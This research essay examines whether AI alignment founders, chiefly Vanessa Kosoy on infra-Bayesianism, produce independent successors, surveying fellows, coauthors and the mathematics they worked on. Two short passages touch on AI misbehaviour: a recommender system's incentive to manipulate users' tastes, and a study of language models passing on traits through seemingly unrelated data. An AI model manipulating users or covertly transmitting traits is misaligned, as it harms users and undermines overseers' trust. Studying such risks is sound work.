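Using the probabilities fixes this, but the expected loss still depends on the agent's choice of worlds and ontology. Infra-Bayesian physicalism therefore bases losses on computations instead. Szucs attributed that step to "computationalism", not to infra-Bayesianism itself. The agent needs infra-Bayesianism because it must leave some facts about computations completely open, including facts about its own source code.

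This is original work on a subject with an extensive literature, and Szucs could explain in detail how it differed from other interpretations of quantum mechanics, so Szucs is clearly a contributor. The post has no coauthor, so it also passes the supervisor test for independence, but Szucs was working with Kosoy when it came out and used a framework Kosoy had published in 2021. We can't tell from the byline who thought of applying the framework to quantum mechanics. Szucs then designed and taught the 2025 online course, which is a stronger sign of independence.

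### Who took the long-term position?

By late 2023, one fellow from Kosoy's first MATS group, whom she didn't name, held a long-term position on the LTA. It was most likely Szucs, who had worked with her for two years by January 2025 and so must have started around the time of that cohort. No other fellow from that winter has a comparable public record on the agenda. But Kosoy also said the cohort's most impressive work was still unpublished, so the position could have gone to a fellow whose name isn't public.

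The position doesn't seem to have led to a permanent place in Kosoy's group. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher at CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, and listed its team as herself and Appel, neither of them a former MATS fellow. The request is undated but was online by March 2026. It was probably written after February 2025, when she was still talking about positions she would be "seeking to create" and didn't mention CORAL. Her PIBBSS announcement in January 2026 offered possible fellowships there.

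LessWrong's topic page lists nothing by Szucs after the course announcement in January 2025. Mathematicians can easily go two years between papers, so Szucs may still be working on the agenda, on a grant or in another job. But the tests for a successor require recent work, and none is public.

### Gabor and other contributors

Hanna Gabor was probably a member of Kosoy's second MATS group, and published *Infra-Bayesian haggling* not long after it, in May 2024. Its subject is part of what CORAL calls "multi-agency", where infra-Bayesianism has a particular advantage over ordinary learning theory.

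Suppose two agents meet every day to divide $10. The first wants to learn how the second bargains, but the second is also learning, and what it does tomorrow depends on its model of the first. Neither can hold a complete model of the other. Learning theorists call this case of nonrealizability the grain of truth problem. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a partial hypothesis, such as "the other agent never accepts less than $4", and plan for the worst case wherever the hypothesis makes no prediction.

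LessWrong's page lists only one post on the agenda each by Gabor and Viktoria Malyasova, so both count as contributors. Malyasova's post, on population games, appeared in March 2023, just after the first MATS group's work, so Malyasova may have been one of those fellows, but the page doesn't confirm this.

Brittany Gelb took a different route, joining CORAL after MIRI's commission. It isn't clear whether she was ever a fellow of Kosoy's in a training programme. Kosoy named only two team members in her request, so Gelb may have joined later or held a temporary place that Kosoy didn't count.

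### Matolcsi tests the guarantees

David Matolcsi spent the first MATS fellowship working out how much infra-Bayesianism can guarantee about an agent's behaviour. Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) restates theorems by Kosoy and others and adds new examples to find where the theory stops working. Matolcsi concluded that the guarantees were so far "pretty weak", but that the theory plausibly got closer to solving the problem.

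An early example shows how badly ordinary learning theory can do. Suppose an agent can choose between an action with no penalty and one with a penalty of 1. It should choose the action with no penalty every time. Under all of its hypotheses, its observations are random, like coin flips, but they actually alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The agent's policy is to take the penalized action as long as the observations alternate perfectly, and to switch permanently to the other action once they don't.

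If the observations were fair coin flips, the pattern would soon break, and the agent would expect to lose only 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 over its whole life. The policy looks almost perfect under the agent's own hypotheses, but in the real world the agent loses on every turn. Matolcsi conceded that the example was contrived, since it's hard to see why anyone would end up with such an agent, but a guarantee that allows this policy is still weak.

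Infra-Bayesianism does better in a related case. Its hypotheses are laws that restrict what the imaginary adversary, Murphy, can do. To put numbers on Matolcsi's example, suppose the agent loses 3 when it observes a 1, nothing when it observes a 0, and an extra 1 when it takes the bad action. The world shows a 1 on every turn whose number is square-free, meaning not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1. About 60.8 percent of whole numbers are square-free, so an agent that takes the bad action whenever it sees this pattern loses about 3 × 0.608 + 1 = 2.82 per turn.

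If the agent's only law lets Murphy do anything, Murphy will show a 1 every turn, and the agent will lose 3 per turn. That is more than the 2.82 the flawed agent would lose to the square-free pattern, so Murphy has no reason to use that pattern, and the agent isn't penalised under the theory for responding badly to it. But if the agent also considers a law that every turn divisible by 4 or 9 must show a 0, Murphy can show a 1 on at most two thirds of turns under that law, and a sensible agent loses 2 per turn. The square-free pattern also satisfies this law, and the flawed agent would still lose 2.82 to it. An agent that does nearly as well as possible under the law therefore can't have this flaw.

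The law leaves out 25 and all larger squares, so it describes only part of the real pattern, but that is enough to protect the agent. A classical agent with similarly simple hypotheses gets no such protection. The main hope of infra-Bayesian learning is that a fairly small set of such partial laws will cover most of what an agent encounters. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could specify which laws are enough while keeping them simple enough for a real agent to hold.

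The hot stove example shows what happens when an agent's laws aren't good enough. The agent has learned that a stove always burns its hand, and it expects the worst wherever it has no law. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. If these surprises are worth more to the agent than avoiding a burn, Murphy wouldn't have allowed them just to trick it into touching the stove. None of the agent's laws explains what is happening, so the theory no longer guarantees that it will leave the stove alone.

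One proposed fix was to add laws that limit how bad everything else can be on average. Matolcsi asked what period the average would cover. If it covers a fixed number of turns, a world with ever longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually break the law. If it covers the agent's whole life, the law has to include the agent's lifespan, and then the agent may be unable to learn whether the law is true. For example, if the law is that the stove burns you for half your life and then turns things to gold, you could test it only by getting burnt for half your life.

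Matolcsi also noted that ordinary methods can handle a common example used to argue for infra-Bayesianism, a string whose even-numbered bits are all the same. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had proved in 2011 that Solomonoff induction eventually predicts those bits correctly. When Matolcsi wrote, it was unknown whether this still held if the even bits were random but biased towards one value. The result slightly weakens the case for a new theory, though Solomonoff induction isn't a practical alternative because it needs unlimited computing power.

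### Kosoy's replies

Kosoy, who evidently wrote the replies under the post, argued that an agent might touch the stove to explore, as early chemists did when they mixed substances for reasons that may have looked foolish to others. She also thought it natural to assume that some set of hypotheses is both rich enough and practical to compute with, because deep learning shows that simple algorithms can do well in very different areas.

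Matolcsi answered that this agent had already explored the stove and knew that it burned, so it was odd for a change in the weather to remove the guarantee. Kosoy replied that a natural learning algorithm wouldn't touch the stove unless some plausible hypothesis favoured it. To rule the behaviour out, she suggested a stricter standard that requires the agent to end up with a policy that remains best when its hypothesis includes a little random noise.

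She then withdrew this suggestion, writing that it "makes no sense". Two laws can both be true of the same world, with one more detailed than the other, and no single policy has to be best under both. She tentatively concluded that the agent may sometimes have to touch the stove, because without a perfect model of the world it can never rule out a hidden benefit to touching it.

This exchange didn't settle the matter, but a former fellow's persistent objection led Kosoy to propose a definition and find its flaw. Few people can help her in this way. A reader who had given up on the 2020 posts could have complained that the theory was too pessimistic, but probably couldn't have said which guarantee failed.

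Matolcsi's other main criticism was ethical. Under the monotonicity principle of infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent has to act as if no event could have negative value. Kosoy considered this a serious problem, but according to Matolcsi, she was sometimes inclined to accept the principle. In April 2023 Matolcsi argued that it also follows from infra-Bayesianism more generally, given some reasonable extra assumptions.

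One of them is that a second identical copy of suffering is less bad than the first. Suppose the badness of n copies grows with the square root of n. The first copy adds 1, but if a trillion copies already exist, the next adds only about 0.0000005. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about everything it can't observe, so it assumes the insides of particles already contain enormous numbers of copies of any suffering it might cause. Causing it once more therefore hardly matters to the agent. It doesn't assume hidden copies of good things exist, so it would accept the torture of one person in return for a child's ice cream.

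Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent must allow for the possibility that anything at all is being simulated somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism assumes this because doing so gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties, which she conjectured would matter for learning, but she didn't know whether the assumption was necessary. She also mentioned other possible ways to avoid the principle. Matolcsi had found a real drawback of one version of the theory, and Kosoy left open whether a better version could avoid it.

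### Is a trained critic a failure?

Matolcsi went on to work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi described spending a little over a year there as a theoretical researcher and becoming sceptical of that agenda too. Matolcsi now works at the European AI Office and has recently written in a personal capacity about international coordination on AI, where probabilities come from, and how ethics should deal with infinities, a topic that also came up in the argument about monotonicity.

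Matolcsi is an independent researcher by the tests used here, and arguably became one while still writing about infra-Bayesianism. The argument about monotonicity was original, Kosoy didn't coauthor it, and she is unlikely to have assigned it. It is the clearest case of one of her known fellows choosing their own problem. But Matolcsi is not a successor, because Matolcsi has left the agenda.

The mentoring didn't produce a successor, but I don't think it failed as mentoring. After a few months with Kosoy, Matolcsi, a mathematician, could test the theory at its weak points, and later produced the explanation that won Wentworth's contest. If the criticisms are right, it was better for Matolcsi to find out after one fellowship than after ten years. If they are wrong, the next LTA researcher still has a clear list of objections to answer.

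MATS and ARC have both found the criticism useful. MATS's description of Kosoy's stream links to Matolcsi's mostly critical review, so applicants can read the case against the agenda before they commit to it. ARC recommended the posts about its research to readers who want to understand the objections. A founder who hid such criticism might recruit more fellows, but would probably lose some of them when they discovered the problems themselves.

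A critic who leaves becomes less useful over time. ARC later wrote that Matolcsi's posts don't reflect much of what it now considers central to its agenda, because that work came afterwards. The 2023 criticisms of infra-Bayesianism could also become outdated, since Kosoy and Appel have kept publishing. Somebody who stayed could check whether a new theorem answers an old objection and, if it doesn't, try to prove one that does.

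Matolcsi left two theoretical agendas for similar reasons, which also suggests that the decision had more to do with Matolcsi's judgement about this kind of theory than with Kosoy's mentoring. We know much less about why the others stopped posting. They may have disagreed with Kosoy, found better jobs or run out of funding.

The table gives the stage that each person's public work supports. All five may have done more in private.

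| Person | Connection to Kosoy | Main work on the agenda | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gergely Szucs | MATS sprint, then about two years working with her | Quantum mechanics, infra-Bayesian logic, online course | Contributor, possibly independent; no listed work since January 2025 |
| David Matolcsi | MATS fellow, 2022–23 | Limits of the guarantees, monotonicity argument, prize-winning explainer | Independent, but left the agenda |
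| Hanna Gabor | Probably a MATS fellow, 2023–24 | Infra-Bayesian haggling | Contributor |
| Viktoria Malyasova | Possibly a MATS fellow, 2022–23 | Mortal population games | Contributor |
| Brittany Gelb | MIRI commission, then CORAL | *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* | Explainer, possibly contributor |

### Two to four places a year

Even if more of the fellows had wanted to stay, Kosoy would have had little to offer them. Her plans to expand the mentoring have also repeatedly fallen through. In 2023 she planned to bring researchers to Israel for short internships, but postponed this indefinitely because of the war.

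The summer programme she planned for 2025 would have taken two to four people from 31 May to 31 August, with a stipend, a weekly video call with Kosoy and a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. At the 6 percent success rate guessed earlier, the chance that at least one of four fellows would become a successor was about 22 percent (1 − 0.94⁴). Judging the programme by that standard would therefore have taken several years.

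Kosoy wrote that interest so far was "modest" and asked people who had decided not to apply why. One reader answered that they had postponed deciding whether to apply until after the online course, because the timing made the two seem connected. Another had asked to see the list of projects before applying, since the application took a fair amount of time. Kosoy then added examples to the announcement.

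The schedule probably discouraged applicants too. They would have sat a mathematics test in April and heard the result in early May, less than a month before the programme began. A postdoc with a summer already planned, or a PhD student who needed a supervisor's permission, might well have given up. Kosoy was still working out the funding when she invited people to express interest, and she later cancelled the programme because she couldn't find the money.

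Her attempt to hire a third researcher for CORAL went no better. She asked for about a year of salary, overheads and travel on Manifund, a website where donors can fund projects directly. The request raised $0 and has no comments. This doesn't prove that nobody wanted to fund the position, because larger funders usually give money outside Manifund.

CORAL had funding from ARIA, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one winner decides where it goes. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund had paid Kosoy directly. Kosoy reported spending about $400,000 over the previous year, or roughly $200,000 for each of the two researchers, including overheads. A group that relies on five funding sources, one of them a lottery, can't easily promise a young mathematician a job for five years.

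Besides money, recruitment and training are also obstacles. Asked on Manifund's form how the project might fail, Kosoy answered first that she might not find a suitable researcher, and second that the person she hired might not be skilled enough. She also planned to train the new researcher before they produced papers together. Even with full funding, then, the new researcher would have depended on her at first and become a successor only some years later.

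PIBBSS solved part of the problem by running the programme for Kosoy. She announced her PIBBSS stream on 14 January 2026, according to the dates in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*. The requirements and the type of project were almost the same as for the cancelled programme, but exceptional fellows might now get a paid research fellowship at CORAL afterwards, if CORAL had the funding.

The summer is over, but there is no public record yet of who took part, what they proved or whether any of them received a CORAL fellowship. It may be too early to expect results, since Szucs's main post came out a year after the MATS sprint. CORAL's current staffing is also unclear, because the only team list is in the Manifund request.

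## Does coauthorship with a founder produce independent researchers?

When Kosoy asked for money to expand CORAL, the only other person on her team was Alexander Appel, who hadn't come through any of her fellowships. Appel was coauthoring work with Kosoy by 2020, two years before her first MATS group, and was still publishing with her in 2025. None of her other collaborators has as long a public record on the LTA.

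### From a short summary to a new theory

Kosoy and Appel had worked together before infra-Bayesianism existed. MIRI's *July 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that a journal had accepted a revised version of Kosoy's paper on estimating quantities that are too hard to compute, with Appel as coauthor.

Infra-Bayesianism itself began as a writing project. Appel wanted to gather Kosoy's scattered posts on incomplete models, which are hypotheses that describe only part of the world, into one short post. Appel and Kosoy report that the mathematics did not work once they looked at the details. Kosoy then found a more general theory that contained her earlier ideas as special cases, and the short post became five months of joint research.

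One of their problems was how an agent should update a set of hypotheses when it learns something. Suppose you watch a fair coin land and then say "heads" or "tails". One of two rules decides your reward, and you have no idea which:

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | 1 for "heads", 0 for "tails" | 0 for "heads", 1 for "tails" |
| Second rule | 0 for "heads", 1 for "tails" | 0.5 for either |

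If you plan to say "tails" every time, you can expect 0.5 under the first rule and 0.75 under the second, so your worst case is 0.5. If you plan to name the side that landed, you can expect 1 under the first rule and 0.25 under the second, so your worst case is 0.25. Always saying "tails" is the better plan.

Now the coin lands heads. Under one rule, saying "heads" earns 1 and saying "tails" earns 0, and under the other it's the reverse. Either answer has a worst case of 0, so you no longer have a reason to follow your plan. You can fix this by remembering what the plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Weighted by the one in two chance of tails, that was worth 0.5 under the first rule and 0.25 under the second. With these amounts added, saying "tails" has a worst case of 0.5 again and saying "heads" has a worst case of 0.25, so you stick to the plan.

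This is why infra-Bayesian hypotheses carry the extra record that put off so many readers of the 2020 posts. Those readers saw only the finished definition, whereas Appel had worked through why simpler definitions failed. An apprenticeship should pass on this kind of tacit knowledge.

Still, Kosoy supplied almost all of the ideas and theorems in that work, so in 2020 Appel was a contributor rather than an independent researcher. Kosoy and Appel also wrote that the sequence wouldn't exist without both of them, so the founder depended on the junior author too.

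### How Kosoy chooses what to prove

In the 2022 AXRP interview, Kosoy told Filan that in her research she turns an informal problem into mathematics and then tries to solve the mathematics. If the solution implies something that makes no sense for the original problem, she goes back and changes her assumptions. Sometimes playing with the mathematics also suggests a better way to think about the informal problem.

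She starts with the strongest simplifying assumptions that don't make the problem trivial. If she can then prove something that takes real work, she has a starting point, and she removes the assumptions one by one. Over time she also has to merge separate lines of research, because the problems affect one another.

A published theorem includes only the assumptions that Kosoy kept. A student could follow every line of the proof without learning why she dropped the others or how she knew when a simplified problem had become trivial. A coauthor sees her make some of those decisions and can argue with her about them.

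The interview gives little sign of Appel making them, though. Kosoy was answering a question about her own work, so she had no reason to mention Appel's share, but the follow-up projects she listed were things she wanted to do. One was an interpretation of quantum mechanics. She had already sketched a construction in which the universe gives every measurable quantity a value, with the usual quantum probabilities for each quantity on its own and complete uncertainty about how the quantities are correlated.

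Kosoy had the idea of applying infra-Bayesian physicalism to quantum mechanics by 2022, before Gergely Szucs joined the MATS sprint. Szucs's long post on the subject has no coauthor, but it developed a problem the founder had chosen. It is still original work, though weaker evidence of independence than the byline suggests.

Bylines can mislead in Appel's case too. Some later researchers cite *Basic Inframeasure Theory*, the first technical post of the 2020 sequence, as Appel's alone, although most of its ideas were Kosoy's.

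### The 2025 regret bounds

Five years after the sequence, Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, worked out when an infra-Bayesian agent can learn to act well. Appel is the first author and probably did more of the work. Theorists often list authors alphabetically, which would also have put Appel first, but the pair pointed out the first authorship when they announced the paper.

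The agent in the paper makes a long series of decisions, and each time the adversary may pick a different distribution from a hypothesis's set, based in part on the agent's past behaviour. In one example, the agent is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but people may react to it in ways it can't predict, partly because of what it did to them earlier.

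Regret here is what the agent could have guaranteed itself if it had known that a hypothesis was true, minus what it earns. In the earlier example of a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.45, an agent that knows this range can guarantee an average of 0.55 per round by betting on tails. If it earns 520 over 1,000 rounds while learning the range, its regret is 550 − 520 = 30. The agent can earn more than the guaranteed amount if its surroundings are not hostile.

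To keep regret low, an agent has to get high reward or learn something whenever it acts. It can fail at both if the true hypothesis and its current beliefs predict the same results for the actions it is taking, because it may then keep getting less reward than it could without finding out. Earlier researchers invented the decision-estimation coefficient to measure this risk for ordinary hypotheses, which assign a single distribution to each action. Appel and Kosoy extended it to hypotheses that assign a set of distributions to each action.

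They first had to redefine what it means for one hypothesis to look like another. A coin whose chance of heads can be anything from 0.3 to 0.45 can look like a coin with a fixed chance of 0.4, because 0.4 is in that range, but the fixed coin can't look like one whose chance keeps moving around the range. They therefore used a measure in which the distance from one hypothesis to another can differ from the distance back.

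They also replaced the sharp cut-off between hypotheses that look similar and those that don't. In the older method they started from, a hypothesis just beyond the cut-off didn't count, and they couldn't prove any bound on regret for such hypotheses. In their version, a hypothesis whose squared distance is twice the cut-off can still count at half weight.

The agent gets its beliefs from an algorithm modelled on a prediction market, in which hypotheses gain influence when outcomes favour them. It chooses a mixture of actions that limits its losses across the hypotheses it can't yet rule out.

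The main result identifies which collections of hypotheses an agent can learn at a reasonable rate, meaning that its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds raised to some power below one. Its average regret per round then shrinks towards zero. The paper's upper and lower limits on regret don't match exactly, but they are close enough to determine whether any given collection can be learned at such a rate. They don't show which collection would be rich enough for the real world, which was one of Matolcsi's main doubts about the theory.

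In one special case, where the agent moves between a limited number of states in repeated episodes, the best earlier bound grew with the two-thirds power of the number of episodes, while the new bound grows with the square root. Over a million episodes, these come to 10,000 and 1,000, before other factors. However, the new bound grows faster with the number of states. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps per episode, it becomes the lower one only after about a billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm is also too slow to use in practice, and the pair left open whether a fast one could achieve a similar bound.

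The problem seems to have grown out of Kosoy's earlier work. In 2022 she told Filan about a paper on two-player games that was equivalent to an infra-Bayesian learning problem, and the special case above improves on a paper of that kind. Kosoy announced a paper on the other special case, linear bandits, in May 2024.

Appel may have brought more of the method. Appel had written in 2024 about logical inductors, the idealised reasoners mentioned earlier, which also work like prediction markets. But the 2020 sequence already discussed them, so this is only weak evidence. Being first author of a paper this difficult shows that Appel can do much more than fill in proof sketches, but it doesn't show that Appel would have chosen the problem without Kosoy.

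### Appel's work without Kosoy

The best evidence that Appel is independent is work outside infra-Bayesianism. *Unifying Bargaining*, a short series Appel published in 2022, compares three ways to divide the gains from cooperation. The Nash bargaining solution starts from what each side would get if talks failed. Shapley values give each member of a group a share based on what that member adds on average, and CoCo values split a game into a cooperative part and a competitive one. Appel proved that the three are equivalent in a suitable general setting, and then looked for something better.

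Appel's proposed improvement, the ROSE value, deals with threats. Suppose Alice has a button that destroys some of Bob's property. In many theories of bargaining, Bob would have to give Alice a bigger share to stop her from pressing it. In a forum comment, Appel, posting as Diffractor, described a theorem that adding such buttons leaves everyone's payoff unchanged under the ROSE value, however powerful the buttons are.

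A game can have several ROSE values, and the players may disagree about which to use. Appel suggested that they bargain over that choice too. If two fair deals would split $100 as 60/40 or 40/60, each player can count on at least $40, so only $20 is still in dispute. Another round of bargaining shrinks the disputed amount further. Appel warned that this was unproved, and later added that the economist John Harsanyi had the same idea earlier.

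Appel wasn't satisfied with ROSE values because they still failed against a more complicated kind of threat. The first replacement seemed to work but felt "unpleasantly hacky, according to my mathematical taste", and it also failed on closer inspection. Appel then found another that felt less hacky and provably avoided the problem. Resolution's founders said this kind of judgement comes from long experience and mentorship. Appel may have learned some of it from Kosoy, but used it on a problem Kosoy had apparently not set.

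Appel has also worked on other people's problems. For example, Appel reduced a conjecture about voting by lottery to one that Appel hoped was simpler, then proved a slightly weaker form of the original conjecture, assuming the new one holds.

*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) came closer to the LTA. This ten-part series adapts updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before making any observations, to agents with limited computing power, and gives an algorithm in the eighth part. The founding infra-Bayesian posts had promised a version of the same decision theory, but judging by the post titles, Appel probably built this one from other tools, such as logical inductors.

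Appel's main work on infra-Bayesianism without Kosoy is the set of exercises that Diffractor and colleagues published in 2022. The exercises show that Appel could teach the theory without her. One of Appel's coauthors, Jack Parker or Connall Garrod, may also have been a paid trainee. A commenter on Abram Demski's job advert later asked whether it had led to a hire who produced anything, and the answer was yes.

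Appel is an independent researcher and still works on the LTA, which makes Appel the strongest candidate to succeed Kosoy among her close collaborators. But Appel has not recently chosen and proved a theorem on the agenda without her. Kosoy has published on the agenda alone or with others, including her 2024 paper on bandits. Appel may prefer to work on the LTA with the person who knows it best, but we can't tell how much of the work would continue if Kosoy left.

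### A paper without Kosoy or Appel

In 2026, a group that included neither of them published original work on the theory. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. Its fourteen junior authors worked under Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago in SPAR, a programme that matches newcomers with research mentors.

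A full infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be an infinite set, so the group needed a way to store one. They kept only its corners, as you can describe a polygon by its vertices, because the worst case always occurs at a corner. The theory's update rule never creates new corners, so the list doesn't grow as the agent learns. As a check, they gave the agent hypotheses with only one corner, and it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

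In the most informative experiment, the agent chose between two levers that gave a reward 70 and 30 percent of the time. In "risky" worlds, the better lever could also cause a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepared for the worst. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, its median regret was about 10. A Bayesian agent that wrongly put the chance of a risky world at 1 percent had a median regret of about 610, while one that used the correct probability did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent.

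When 99 percent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, about a hundred times that of a Bayesian agent that knew the odds. The results therefore favour infra-Bayesianism where mistakes are very harmful and nobody knows how likely they are.

These are small experiments in settings where the agent's actions don't change its future situation, so they are far from the problems in the LTA. But building the agent is a contribution, and Kosoy didn't coauthor the work. Rapoport supervised trainees on it and, by the tests used here, is another candidate successor. One workshop paper with fifteen authors is weak evidence, and it doesn't record who chose the problem or how Rapoport learned the theory.

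The group cites two parts of Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, so the explainer has reached people who then published research. They also had a mentor, so it's hard to say how much the explainer helped. Either way, people can now contribute to infra-Bayesianism without spending years as Kosoy's coauthor, at least when putting existing definitions into practice.

### Other founders and their coauthors

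Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind has worked with a larger group of junior researchers, the Causal Incentives Working Group. They draw diagrams of how an AI system's decisions affect the world and its reward, then use them to work out what the system has an incentive to do. For example, a video recommendation system that earns reward for clicks can change users' tastes, which affect future clicks. The diagram has a path from the system's decision through users' tastes to its reward, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate those tastes.

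James Fox and Lewis Hammond published a paper with Everitt in 2021 on diagrams with several agents. Two years later, they and Matt MacDermott published *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* without him. It covers agents that forget their earlier decisions, and is clearly on the same agenda. Ryan Carey, who had written papers with Everitt since 2020, published one without him in 2024 on when information is valuable to a decision-maker.

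Fox, Hammond and Carey had an advantage over Appel because they were doctoral students at Oxford, with their own supervisors and funding. Fox and Hammond's supervisors were also coauthors on the 2023 paper. The three could therefore disagree with Everitt, or write without him, and still have a job. Having this support also makes it harder to credit Everitt with their independence. Not everyone who became independent made this agenda their main work. Hammond later helped run the Cooperative AI Foundation, which has a different focus.

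Scott Garrabrant of MIRI introduced finite factored sets in 2021 as a way to infer which of several variables comes first. Suppose two people each flip a coin, and a third variable records whether the coins match. The first person's coin determines their result, but whether the coins match depends on both. Garrabrant calls the coins that determine a variable its history. The first person's result comes before the match because its history is part of the match's history.

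In 2022, Magdalena Wache published an illustrated explainer of the idea. Two years later, Wache, Matthias Mayer and three others coauthored *Factored Space Models* with Garrabrant, which develops the theory into an alternative to the usual causal diagrams. Wache went from explaining the idea to helping extend it, as Gelb may have done for infra-Bayesianism. Garrabrant had published on other subjects in between, so his coauthors probably helped keep the work going. But he is the first author, and the paper doesn't show that the others would continue without him.

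John Wentworth and David Lorell look more like Kosoy and Appel. They study natural latents, which are hidden quantities that different observers should be able to agree on, such as the bias of a coin. Once you know the bias, seeing some flips doesn't help you predict the others, and you can estimate it well from a thousand flips even if you leave any one out. The idea grew out of Wentworth's earlier work on why people and machines might form the same concepts. He and Lorell have published on it together since 2023, including the main papers. Lorell has stayed with the agenda, but his independence is hard to judge from joint work.

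Alex Turner's mentees became independent fastest, but they mostly moved away from the original theory. Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory in 2022. They argued that rewards during training give an agent many separate drives, or "shards", that become active in different situations, and don't necessarily make the agent want reward itself. In 2023, Turner and a group of mentees found parts of a maze-solving network that drew it towards a piece of cheese, and changed its behaviour by editing those parts. The group then applied similar methods to language models.

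Alex Cloud worked with Turner on a 2024 paper about training chosen parts of a network to hold chosen abilities. The next year, without Turner, Cloud co-led a well-known paper showing that language models can pass on traits through data that looks unrelated to them. Cloud has also mentored alongside Turner. None of this requires shard theory to be true, so Turner has trained an independent researcher who isn't clearly a successor.

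| Founder | Junior researcher | First joint work | First research without the founder | Still on the agenda? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Appel | By 2020 | 2022, on bargaining | Yes, in joint papers |
| Everitt | Fox and Hammond | 2021 | 2023, on the same agenda | Partly; Hammond took up cooperative AI |
| Everitt | Carey | 2020 | 2024, on the same agenda | Yes, as of 2024 |
| Garrabrant | Wache and Mayer | 2024 | None prominent on this agenda | Too early to tell |
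| Wentworth | Lorell | 2023 | None prominent on this agenda | Yes, in joint papers |
| Turner | Cloud | 2024 | 2025, on another subject | Not clearly |

The researchers who published on the same agenda without its founder had other senior people to work with. Those who worked in a close pair with the founder stayed with the agenda but kept coauthoring with them. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and people who stopped writing with a founder early on are easy to overlook. But a founder who wants a successor may do well to find the junior colleague a second collaborator.

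### What apprenticeship costs the founder

Nobody has published how many hours Kosoy and Appel spend working together. If they met for five hours a week, 46 weeks a year, they would spend 1,150 hours together over five years. That is more than three times the 340 hours estimated earlier for mentoring enough fellows to get one successor. At CORAL's reported spending of about $200,000 per researcher per year, supporting one researcher for five years would cost about $1 million.

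However, most of that time and money also went toward research. Appel wrote up the 2020 sequence and led the 2025 paper, whereas a typical fellow slows the mentor down. Kosoy may therefore have lost very little overall by training Appel, but only because Appel was so good. A mentor loses much more on a junior colleague who needs five hours a week and never reaches the point of leading a paper.

Kosoy has tried to reduce this risk by choosing people who can already do research. In April 2022, she advertised for a remote researcher to join her at ALTER and required a record of proving non-trivial original theorems. She later closed the position. If she hired anyone, that person had left the team by the time she listed only herself and Appel as members of CORAL.

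Her roles at CORAL, ALTER and the Technion have also left her little time to train anyone. A founder in this position can probably keep up only one or two close collaborations, so losing one would set the agenda back by years.

Close collaborators can also leave other people without an up-to-date explanation of their work. Two people who talk every week can manage without a textbook, so it's easy for them to put off writing one. By early 2022, Appel thought that many of the published posts no longer gave the best explanation of the theory and was writing a "living textbook" to keep up with new results. The founders now send beginners to Gelb's course instead.

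A founder and coauthor can also miss work by outsiders. Kosoy acknowledged to Filan that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already published an update rule equivalent to the one in the 2020 posts. They had described it in different mathematical language and hadn't connected it to reinforcement learning. A collaborator trained in economics might have recognised it sooner.

Finally, two people may leave together. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of losing both would be 1 percent. An added 10 percent chance that their shared funding ends and both have to find other jobs would raise that to about 11 percent. Kosoy and Appel may share only part of their funding, because MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund made their grants to Kosoy directly and not to CORAL. Those grants might let her carry on for a while if CORAL's money ran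 out, even if Appel had to find another job.

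## Why did singular learning theory gain a research team?

Kosoy's request for money to hire a third researcher was online in March 2026. A month later Timaeus, the non-profit that applies singular learning theory (SLT) to AI safety, had about 20 people and wanted to hire at least four more. SLT's use in alignment also began with one mathematician, Daniel Murfet. Timaeus started in 2023 with about a third of what CORAL later spent in a year, so a bigger budget can't explain its early success.

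### Watanabe's books and Murfet's students

Sumio Watanabe set out SLT in two books, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) and *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018). They cover "singular" models, in which many settings of the parameters can give exactly the same predictions. Neural networks are singular. For example, in a common kind of network, doubling the weights leading into a unit and halving those leading out of it doesn't change the network's behavior. Most results in classical statistical learning theory assume that the model isn't singular, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes.

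Watanabe wrote about statistics, and some of the research that followed has nothing to do with alignment. For example, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) extends his mathematics and cites its use in choosing between statistical models.

Murfet was unusually well prepared to read Watanabe's books. He worked at the University of Melbourne on algebraic geometry, mathematical logic and some mathematical physics, according to MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* page. Most machine learning researchers would get stuck on Watanabe's proofs, because they rely on a deep theorem from algebraic geometry about removing singularities from geometric shapes.

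Murfet ran a seminar on the theory and supervised students, who could study it as part of a degree. One of them, Liam Carroll, wrote a master's thesis on phase transitions in neural networks in 2021, two years before his well-known explainer sequence came out. Lightspeed Grants funded a period of independent research in which he wrote explainers and coauthored papers.

Readers of Carroll's sequence could soon meet the people doing the research. Online introductory lectures led up to a conference in Berkeley in June and July 2023. A retreat in Amsterdam followed in September, a hackathon in Melbourne in October and a conference in Oxford in November. The Oxford conference lasted seven days and drew academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. Afterwards, the organisers spent two days introducing senior researchers to long-term open problems.

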